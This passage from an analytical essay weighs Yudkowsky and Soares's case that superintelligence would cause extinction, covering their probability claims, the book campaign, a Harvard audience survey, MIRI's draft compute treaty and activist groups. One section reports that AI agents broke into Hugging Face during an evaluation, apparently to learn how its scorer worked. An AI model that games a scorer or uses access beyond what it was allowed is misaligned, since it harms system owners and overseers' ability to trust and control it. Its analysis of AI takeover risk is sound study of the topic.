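| Claim | How strongly they put it |
|---|---|
| Developers grow AI and do not design its thinking | Close to certain; stated as fact |
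| A superintelligence would pursue goals | Likely; "very likely" in *The Problem* |
| Its goals would be the wrong ones | "Very likely" in *The Problem*; the authors call goals that match human values "vanishingly unlikely" |
| It would take the resources people need | Close to certain if it cares nothing for people; a "top guess" if it cares slightly |
| It would win | Close to certain |
| There would be no second attempt | Close to certain |

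The largest jump in the argument is from the claim that training is unreliable to the claim that it will almost surely produce fatal goals. An unreliable method can still work half the time. *Are you just pessimistic?* tries to close this gap by arguing that good outcomes are a tiny target. It gives the example of a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end that way, but the prediction is still absurd because it is so specific and nothing is steering towards it. The essay argues that a future in which superintelligence leaves people flourishing is similarly specific.

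However, AI developers are trying to produce systems that treat people well, whereas nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, so the comparison works only if the developers' efforts have very little influence on the result. That is the disputed premise about training, and counting possible goals can't settle it. An enormous number of rules would fit the data used to train a neural network, and most of them would give nonsense on anything new. Yet trained networks often handle new cases well, so training evidently favours some rules over others. Yudkowsky's answer in "AGI Ruin" was that abilities carry over to new situations more reliably than good behaviour does. If he is right, systems that treat people well are as hard to produce as the book implies, but someone who thinks he is only probably right has no reason to be nearly certain of extinction.

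### Multiplying the premises

The conclusion needs all five premises, so modest doubts about each add up. The figures below are invented and assume that a reader is equally confident in each premise if the earlier ones are true.

| Confidence in each premise | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

Most people would doubt some steps more than others. A reader might be 99 percent sure that developers grow AI, 80 percent sure that training would leave it with the wrong goals, 90 percent sure that it would then take people's resources, 95 percent sure that it would win and 85 percent sure that there would be no second attempt. Multiplying these gives 58 percent.

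In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog split the argument into five stages of his own and multiplied his probabilities for them, which gave a 2.6 percent chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone.

Yudkowsky had named this pattern the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years earlier. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way make three mistakes. They don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones have happened, they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

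The first mistake can make a large difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader's only doubt about the argument is a 10 percent chance that researchers learn to read and correct an AI's goals, and that the reader thinks all five premises hold if they don't. Each premise then has a 90 percent chance of being true, and so do all five together. Multiplying the five chances as if the premises were independent would wrongly give 59 percent.

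Max accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes. He thinks the blogger counted some reasons for hope twice, first as reasons ordinary training would work and again as reasons researchers would fix it if it didn't. He also thinks the five stages leave out other ways to die, such as people using an obedient superintelligence to build a biological weapon. He then applies the method in reverse to show that it can give any answer. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century is 63 percent.

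Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge in a passage that *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* reproduces. He says that people can make almost anything sound improbable by adding stages, but that they also often forget to multiply when an argument does need several things to be true. Soares himself multiplied the probabilities of three stages to reach 77 percent in his comments on Carlsmith's report, so he can hardly object to multiplication as such. Multiplying is sound as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier stages and the final figure allows for other routes to the same outcome.

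The same warning applies to arguments for pessimism. If making a superintelligence safe requires 24 things to go right on the first try, and each independently has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all of them go right is only 29 percent. But the problems may be related, so that solving one mostly solves the rest.

### From a number to a title

Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. By 2025 he was telling a reporter it was 99.5 percent. The title he and Soares chose has no number, and in some ways it is clearer, because it names an outcome and, unlike the 99.5 percent figure, states a condition. But it leaves out "probably" and the book's condition about current techniques. Read literally, it covers even a superintelligence that people build carefully a century from now, which Yudkowsky and Soares think could go well.

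In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the book's title expresses "complete certitude". They compare themselves to someone who sees a friend raise a vial of poison and shouts that the friend will die, without stopping to add that a brilliant doctor might save the friend, perhaps with lasting paralysis. They also write on that page that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, and that people will die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes.

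Soares gave a similar explanation in an August 2026 interview with Exame, published in September. He said people should read the title like the sentence "if our bus goes off that cliff, we will die". A tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, he said, but it is common sense to stop the bus before discussing the exact odds. He also stressed that the first word of the title is "if".

Both comparisons make clear how Yudkowsky and Soares want people to take the sentence, but they do little to show that it is true. People know what poison and cliffs do because many have died from them, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Stopping a bus also barely inconveniences the passengers, whereas a halt would mean giving up a great deal if AI turned out to be safe. A passenger who doubted that there was a cliff would reasonably want to discuss the odds first.

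Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking about a summary of his argument in which AI might kill people, Soares accepted the gist but adjusted the wording. He said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect," which is less absolute than the book's title.

*The Problem*, which MIRI first published nine months before the book, also makes claims of varying strength. It says that if somebody develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result "will be an unprecedented catastrophe". It then calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, and a few lines later describes the technology as "likely to cause human extinction". Somebody who put the chance at 60 percent could agree with the last two statements but not with the first. The page also quotes Hinton,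 who once gave a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years and later put the existential threat above 50 percent. His authority is a reason to take extinction seriously, but neither of his estimates is close to certainty.

*Are you just pessimistic?* says in a note that even a "fifty-fifty" chance of superintelligence killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response, so the book could have claimed much less if its only aim were to justify a halt. The note adds that people also need to understand the problem, or governments will probably choose badly targeted policies. That explains why the book tries to teach the argument, but not why its title leaves out "probably". The omission fits MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, in which Duleba rejected advice to soften the message. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*,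 MIRI's side and its more cautious critics both say what they sincerely believe, and each happens to think its own message is better public relations.

Max denies that the book asks readers to be nearly certain. He thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave anyone extremely confident. He writes that the authors' pessimism came from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. A commenter on his post replied that people who buy a book with this title can fairly expect it to explain why extinction is almost certain, not just possible. The commenter wanted a disclaimer in the introduction saying that a short book could not contain all the reasons for the authors' confidence.

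This commenter had once asked Yudkowsky in person why his estimate was so high and got an answer about rockets, which did not seem to be an explanation. The commenter pointed out that plenty of researchers know of no alignment proposal that would work, yet don't put the risk at 99 percent. Another reader suggested that those researchers, unlike Yudkowsky, still place substantial hope in things nobody has thought of yet. If so, much of the difference between a high estimate and a nearly certain one comes from a judgement about unknown possibilities, which is very hard to convey in an argument. A newcomer who adopts the 99 percent estimate from the book has probably taken that judgement on trust.

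### How the supplement answers objections

Some of the supplement is about the authors' motives. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they describe themselves as more optimistic than most people about nuclear power and genetic engineering, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst forms of climate change. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they respond to the charge that they are prejudiced against machines by writing that they are technophiles. They think rushing to build superintelligence would kill everyone alive now and also ruin the hopes of people who look forward to a future with AI.

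Most objections to the premise about resources offer some reason why an AI would keep people around. *Resources for Chapter 5* repeatedly replies that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

Some people hope that an AI would find humans fascinating. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* answers that if an AI did value something like humans as the most interesting thing possible, the result would probably be horrible, and that being kept as historical relics would be horrible too. Others expect any intelligent system to be curious, since a curious person sometimes finds buried treasure that a purely practical one would miss. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* replies that human curiosity is an instinct evolution shaped because investigating certain things tended to be useful, and that an AI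 could work out when investigation is useful without having the instinct.

A harder objection is that an AI trained on human writing might care about people slightly, and that this would be enough, because a superintelligence that controlled the universe could keep humanity comfortable with a billionth of its resources. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* replies that an AI could care a little without caring in the right way. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences would also interfere with its concern for people. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve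 humans might change them too.

These examples show that slight concern does not guarantee a good future. They give less support to the claim that everyone dies, because people survive in several of them. An AI that kept humanity under the moral rules of the 2020s would take away most of humanity's future, which would count as doom under the wider definition that includes comparable losses, but it would not cause extinction. The authors consider such outcomes unlikely too, and expect reality never to start down this path. But they write "we'd mostly guess" and "our top guess" here, which is much weaker than the title. They also say that the target is not literally impossible to hit, but that people are unlikely to hit it by rushing.

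### The agents that attacked real systems

In 2026 AI agents did some of what the book had warned about, on a small scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the agents in such incidents resemble the rogue agents some people fear. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

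Soares told Exame that he saw signs of his argument in such incidents. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. He said that today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once they stop failing, there will be no second chance to learn from the mistake.

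The incidents are fairly good evidence that training can leave a system with habits its developers did not want, including some that do real damage. METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which fits Soares's account of systems that learn whatever helps them get a good result. The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would want anything fatal to everyone, or whether people could stop it. OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to investigate afterwards, and developers can now train and guard against this behaviour. Christiano expected developers to learn from weaker systems in this way, though Soares would answer that those systems were too weak to have won.

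Max writes that even if language models showed no worrying signs, he would not believe they were aligned, because human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. That view is defensible, but if attacks by AI agents make the book's argument more likely to be true, years without one would have to make it at least a little less likely.

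## 2025–2026: readers, donors and politicians reached by the book campaign

In the months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, MIRI shared the manuscript with scientists, former officials and other well-known people, and published some of their praise in *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the book "clearly written and compelling". Jon Wolfsthal, a former nuclear security adviser to President Obama, thought it made a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation".

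Some other endorsers were more guarded. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Suzanne Spaulding, a former head of the government's main cybersecurity agency, told readers they didn't have to agree with its predictions. MIRI was surprised that respected people would attach their names to such a blunt title, but their endorsements are poor evidence that they shared the founders' estimates. A shopper who sees only the names could easily assume they did.

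Serving officials were more cautious. MIRI reports that many people in Congress and the executive branch declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Outsiders cannot check this account or Duleba's earlier claim that people at other organisations privately agreed with MIRI.

### Sales

MIRI asked its supporters to preorder the book because preorders help a book onto bestseller lists. It encouraged them to buy extra copies for friends and family, but not just to inflate sales figures. Soares held a question-and-answer session for people who had already preordered, and MIRI says the preorders surprised some of the publisher's staff.

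According to a LessWrong post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction. MIRI (2026) told supporters that the book might never have made the list without them. A commenter on the post wondered what the ranking meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon.

There appears to be no reliable public figure for total sales, but lists in the trade magazine Publishers Weekly give a rough upper limit on early hardcover sales in the United States. The lists use Circana BookScan figures, which come from bookshops, wholesalers and distributors (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The book was 13th in hardcover nonfiction in its first week, on the list as reprinted in WTOP's *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW*. David McCullough's *History Matters*, which was ninth, sold at most 9,217 copies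 that week, so Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold no more than that. Their book was outside the top 25 for the next two weeks, when the book in 25th place sold 3,694 copies (Publishers Weekly, *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction*, 2025) and then 3,735 (Publishers Weekly).

The three limits add up to about 16,600 hardcovers in three weeks. They leave out e-books, audiobooks, foreign sales and later sales, so the true readership must be larger. For comparison, Kamala Harris's new book sold 170,124 hardcovers in its first week.

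By the summer of 2026 the book was also available in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in.

### Interviews and reviews

Far more people heard Yudkowsky and Soares talk about the book than bought it in those first weeks. They appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and the BBC, and on podcasts including *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. MIRI counts millions of views for these appearances. A view can be a few seconds or a whole interview, and even a whole interview covers less of the argument than the book. If the campaign changed many people's minds, most of them probably had to take more on trust than a careful reader of the book would.

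The New Yorker and The Guardian listed the book among the best of 2025, while Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic was hostile. MIRI says journalists' reactions were often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

People also disagreed about how much attention the subject was getting. In December 2025 MIRI wrote that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and that its staff found friends and strangers much more aware of the issue. Three months later Soares was interviewed for a podcast episode titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). According to its introduction, the public had moved on from the fears of 2023 and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. MIRI's staff are likely to meet people who have heard of their work, so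 the staff's impressions are weak evidence of how aware the wider public is.

### A survey of one audience

No published survey or experiment appears to have measured the book's effect on its readers' beliefs. In December 2025 MIRI was still looking for someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. The closest evidence concerns people who heard Soares talk about the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Greg Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, moderated it.

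Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he began by describing mad scientists who breed "incredibly intelligent razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of robots, factories and weapons. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

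The survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. It set no deadline. People chose one of seven ranges. Most (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, but the mean, counting each answer as the middle of its range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

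Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's estimate was already about 34 points higher than that of AI researchers, who had given a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent when a 2023 survey asked them a similar question. The event added about 6 points. The comparison with the researchers is loose, because they did not have to assume unimpeded development and had answered more than two years earlier. Still, it suggests that an event like this mostly attracts people who are already worried. Some of them may have become worried because of the founders, since nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts.

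Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the danger, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Their confidence also rose more than any other group's. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that experts react differently, but the overall tendency for people who knew less to change their estimates more was statistically strong.

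Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They probably had, but the survey doesn't show why. Newcomers would feel surer afterwards whether they had followed the argument or simply found Soares impressive. No second audience heard a different talk for comparison, and people answered straight after an hour on the subject, when they may have felt some pressure to sound worried. The survey does suggest that the founders' public case can raise the estimates of people who have heard little of it, at least for an evening, but that the average remains well short of the founders' near-certainty.

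### Donors and a larger staff

A donation is better evidence of support than a view because it costs the donor money. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million.

According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, matched the first $1.6 million, for a total of $3.4 million. This was 57 percent of the goal but still MIRI's most successful fundraiser. The 155 returning donors gave 62 percent of the individual donations, so a good number of its old supporters had accepted the new strategy. The 195 new donors gave about $3,500 each on average, which suggests they were more likely to be committed supporters than casual readers of a bestseller.

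In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors had in December. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, but the two gifts are better evidence of two rich people's convictions than of how widely the founders' views had spread.

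Donors didn't have to share the founders' estimates either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent might well pay for a campaign to prevent it. In a reply under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI representative explained that it mainly wanted donors who would let it try unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively. Such donors need to trust MIRI's judgement a good deal, even if they disagree with its forecast.

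MIRI spent part of the money on communications staff. In December 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. By March 2026, according to MIRI's newsletter, it had grown from 5 people to 13. The figure of 5 probably leaves out Yudkowsky and Soares. Even before the large gifts, MIRI had expected its spending to rise from $7.1 million in 2025 to around $8 million in 2026, including about $3.2 million for outreach.

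### Contact with politicians

In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons about the race to build superintelligence, according to MIRI. Aaron Scher, a researcher on its technical governance team, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about checking compliance with AI agreements.

US Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026. The next month he mentioned the book when he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed his bill as a sign that policymakers were beginning to recognise the danger, but thought a domestic law was no substitute for international coordination.

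Yudkowsky and Soares also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a nine-minute video of the meeting. On 30 April he hosted an online forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". According to MIRI, he told viewers that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. Sanders proposed international cooperation on AI, and pointed to Cold War nuclear treaties and cooperation on pandemics. He spoke of regulating AI through a treaty, which could mean much less than the halt MIRI wants.

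These public acts show that at least two members of Congress were willing to associate themselves with the founders, but not that the founders changed either man's mind. A politician who already worries about AI has good reason to hold up a book that supports his view, and Sanders cited warnings from many other experts at his forum.

MIRI claimed more influence in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, where it wrote that "various" members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, but it named none of them. This claim deserves less weight than Sherman's announcement because politicians are usually polite to authors and MIRI was asking for money. MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. Publicity for Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) mentions citations of the book in Congress and the House of Lords,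 but an advertisement for an author's event is not an independent source.

### The draft agreement

MIRI also tried to show politicians what a halt would involve. It put a draft treaty on the book's website at publication, and its technical governance team published a fuller version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

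The agreement's main limit is on the computation used to train an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be prohibited. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would prohibit training another system on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

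The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a training run at the ceiling would achieve what now takes 243 times as much computing power (3^5), and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A later post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* suggests that the computing power needed to catch up with existing systems may be falling by a factor of 60 a year. If so, research restrictions matter even more, and a limit on computing power alone would soon have very little effect.

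Inspectors would check compliance mainly by tracking chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the machines in monitored facilities, but the coalition would later try to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

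The 16-chip limit would make it slow to break the outright ban in secret, but it would do much less to prevent smaller training runs that require approval from going ahead without it. If an H100 sustains about 10^15 operations a second in training, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10^22.

Research is harder to monitor than chips because a researcher can write down a new idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this could work because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

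Members would first enforce the agreement through diplomacy and economic sanctions, and by denying chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it. If those measures failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. That phrase is much milder than the one about airstrikes in Yudkowsky's TIME article, though it seems to allow them.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt could last decades. They also accept that people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers and data centres. On the risk of abuse, they argue that the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument assumes that somebody manages to align the superintelligence, which MIRI thinks very unlikely,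 so it is aimed at readers who worry more about tyranny than extinction.

Scher and colleagues also argue from other people's premises about the risk of extinction. They quote the book's claim that everyone would die, but repeatedly argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They add that someone might support a halt because of unemployment, war or misuse. A politician could adopt the whole proposal without believing anything close to the founders' estimates, so support for a treaty does not by itself show that those estimates have spread.

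No government is about to sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will did not exist, and proposed building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with measures for transparency and trust between countries. They thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that delay would make it less adequate. Once somebody had trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control its use as well as any new training. MIRI has since published a memo by Joe Rogero that collects signs of Chinese interest in AI governance. The memo is relevant to the common objection that China would never agree, but public statements of interest don't show that China would let American inspectors into its data centres.

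### A film, a news channel and the autumn of 2026

On 26 March 2026 *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas. It follows the director Daniel Roher as he tries to find out whether AI will turn out all right while he and his wife prepare for a baby. The film-makers interviewed two MIRI staff, including Yudkowsky, who is one of many people in the film. MIRI had no part in making it, but promoted it much as it had promoted its own book. It asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, bring friends or book an entire cinema, and said it might help with the cost.

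MIRI later reported the film team's figure of around 80,000 tickets sold in the first ten days. The team said these sales brought in more than a typical documentary earns in its whole run. MIRI thought the film had not reached "a critical mass". As with the book, an unknown number of the early purchases were by people who already agreed.

MIRI's next project was AI StopWatch, a news channel with daily posts and a podcast, launched in the first half of 2026. It is a clear example of the "wave" content in Duleba's 2024 strategy. The writers cover jobs, privacy, robots and low-quality AI content as well as extinction, because MIRI hopes that people who come for those subjects will then listen to its views on the long-term danger. This may well work, but partly because readers who have found MIRI sensible about jobs for six months will trust it more about extinction. That is a reason to take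 its view seriously, though not a very good one, since the two subjects require different knowledge.

After Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development, MIRI urged its supporters to ask their political representatives to back an international halt, a much larger request. In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, MIRI's governance team published a post on "warning shots", smaller incidents that might alert people to a larger danger, and on how to predict which ones will lead to an effective response.

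By the autumn, MIRI said in a post titled "Meeting the moment" that the global conversation on AI had begun. It pointed to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and the series of incidents with rogue AI. In another post, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed for MIRI, Scher wrote that policymakers had only recently become aware of the danger. MIRI's campaign may have prepared some of them to take the news seriously. But the events MIRI listed came from inside the AI companies and would have alarmed many people who had never heard of the book. MIRI also offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book to people who wanted one for themselves or a friend.

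## 2023–2026: newcomers to the field and activists

In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold to found the protest group PauseAI. "I cry every other day," he told Meaker (2023) for the WIRED article *Safety First*. Each time he said goodbye to his parents or friends, he felt it could be the last. He seems to have got most of his fear from sources other than the founders' estimates, though someone who took those estimates literally might feel the same way.

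Meindertsma first became worried when he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Meaker connects Meindertsma's later alarm with the rapid improvement of chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and with people such as Hinton. Bostrom's book makes it harder to settle whether MIRI's founders influenced Meindertsma, because Garfinkel credited Bostrom and Yudkowsky together with developing the concern about AI. Anyone who learned the argument from Bostrom probably learned some of Yudkowsky's ideas at second hand, but could have done so without ever hearing the founders' estimates.

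### What PauseAI asks for

On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, Meindertsma explained PauseAI's policy by starting from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He added that PauseAI was not necessarily asking for six months. On its *About Us* page, the group states its goal as a pause in frontier development "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control".

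A pause with no end date is closer to what Yudkowsky demanded in TIME than to the six-month pause proposed in the letter. Meindertsma founded PauseAI less than ten weeks after the TIME article came out, and it may well have influenced him. But his own explanation refers to the letter, and anyone who thinks six months is too short could come to favor an open-ended pause on their own.

Meindertsma's other public arguments also rely on more conventional authorities. In a joint post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he and Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, began their case for a pause with the May 2023 extinction statement, then mentioned the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister. Yudkowsky appears in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, with his warning that "if we go ahead on this everyone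 will die", but alongside Bengio, Hinton and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

These citations are only moderate evidence of where Meindertsma's views came from. A campaigner whom Yudkowsky had completely convinced might still quote a prime minister, because prime ministers are better known. But the citations do show that PauseAI could make its case without relying on MIRI's reputation.

PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its members later protested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and outside OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024. PauseAI now has national chapters. MIRI had chosen not to organise protests and was happy to leave them to others.

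### Other protests and the October 2025 statement

StopAI, a separate group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. MIRI thinks that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, so its demands differ from StopAI's.

In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London. They began early in the month, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, so reading the finished book can't have prompted them, though Yudkowsky's earlier writing could have. A hunger strike is good evidence of conviction but not of anyone's estimate of extinction risk, because even a 10 percent chance of everyone dying would seem to many people a good enough reason for one.

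The march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 also doesn't show how likely its participants thought extinction was. The book had been out for six months by then, and some marchers had probably read it, but people could join without giving an estimate, whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 95 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, published about five weeks after the book, is closer to MIRI's policy. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Bourgon had proposed something similar to the Senate in 2023.

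The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning for a pause since March 2023, before MIRI had a policy campaign. The book may have made it easier to call for a prohibition, but the institute had its own reasons and supporters. The statement gave no probability of extinction, so people could sign it without sharing the founders' estimates.

### The charge of violence

Some critics think the founders' ideas lead to violence. In his essay "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), Ian Duncan blames at least six killings on the Zizians, a violent offshoot of the rationality community. He claims the group took its theory directly from rationalist teaching.

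That is a serious claim about a whole subculture. Even if it is correct, it doesn't establish that the killers acted on a forecast of extinction, let alone that they wanted to bring about a halt. Yudkowsky had told readers of "Death with Dignity" not to break their ethical rules for a last-ditch plan, and after the TIME article he warned that calling his proposal violent could encourage terrorism.

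Other people infer the opposite, that AI researchers can't really expect extinction because they would be bombing data centres if they did. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reports this reaction to the warnings of September 2026 and disagrees with it. The inference only works if bombing a data centre would make extinction less likely. Yudkowsky thinks only a worldwide agreement would do that, and an attack by a few individuals could make governments less willing to listen to anyone who wants such an agreement.

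### PauseAI's list of estimates

Newcomers can easily find the founders' numbers in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, which ranks well-known people's estimates from highest to lowest. Yudkowsky is second, behind the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is last. He thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out.

PauseAI has added some ordinary dangers to the ranking for comparison. Ten trigger pulls in Russian roulette rank just below Yudkowsky's estimate. With one bullet in six chambers and a spin of the cylinder before each pull, the player has about an 84 percent chance of dying (1 − (5/6)^10). A single pull, with a 17 percent chance of death, ranks just below the estimate of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

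The list shows how widely informed people disagree. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often don't give a deadline. This can change the ranking a lot. Scott Alexander put Christiano's estimate at 10 to 20 percent in March 2023, but PauseAI ranks Christiano above Meindertsma, whose estimate is 40 percent. PauseAI's figure for Christiano probably covers more ways for the future to go badly.

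Meindertsma notes in his own entry that "the remaining 60% consists largely of 'we can pause'." His 40 percent is therefore unconditional, and his estimate for a world without a pause must be higher. If, for example, a successful pause accounts for 45 of those 60 percentage points, the chance of no such pause is 55 percent. All 40 points of doom fall within that 55 percent, so his conditional estimate would be 40/55, or 73 percent. He could be fairly close to MIRI about the danger of carrying on and much more hopeful about politics, which would fit his decision to put his job on hold to organise protests.

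The list also includes the mean answer of 44 AI safety researchers in 2021. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* describes a survey that went to about 117 people, of whom 44 replied. This appears to be the survey in which five MIRI researchers gave answers averaging 80 percent. If so, their answers raised the mean by several points, and a newcomer would take that mean for the view of the field in general.

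Yudkowsky advises against using p(doom) at all, and PauseAI did not get the idea of ranking people by it from him. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also includes a note expressing "concerns with the practice". PauseAI doesn't need its readers to share Yudkowsky's estimate. It ends its ranking page by telling them that, no matter how high their own p(doom) is, they probably agree that AI companies should not gamble with everyone's future.

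### People who work on AI safety

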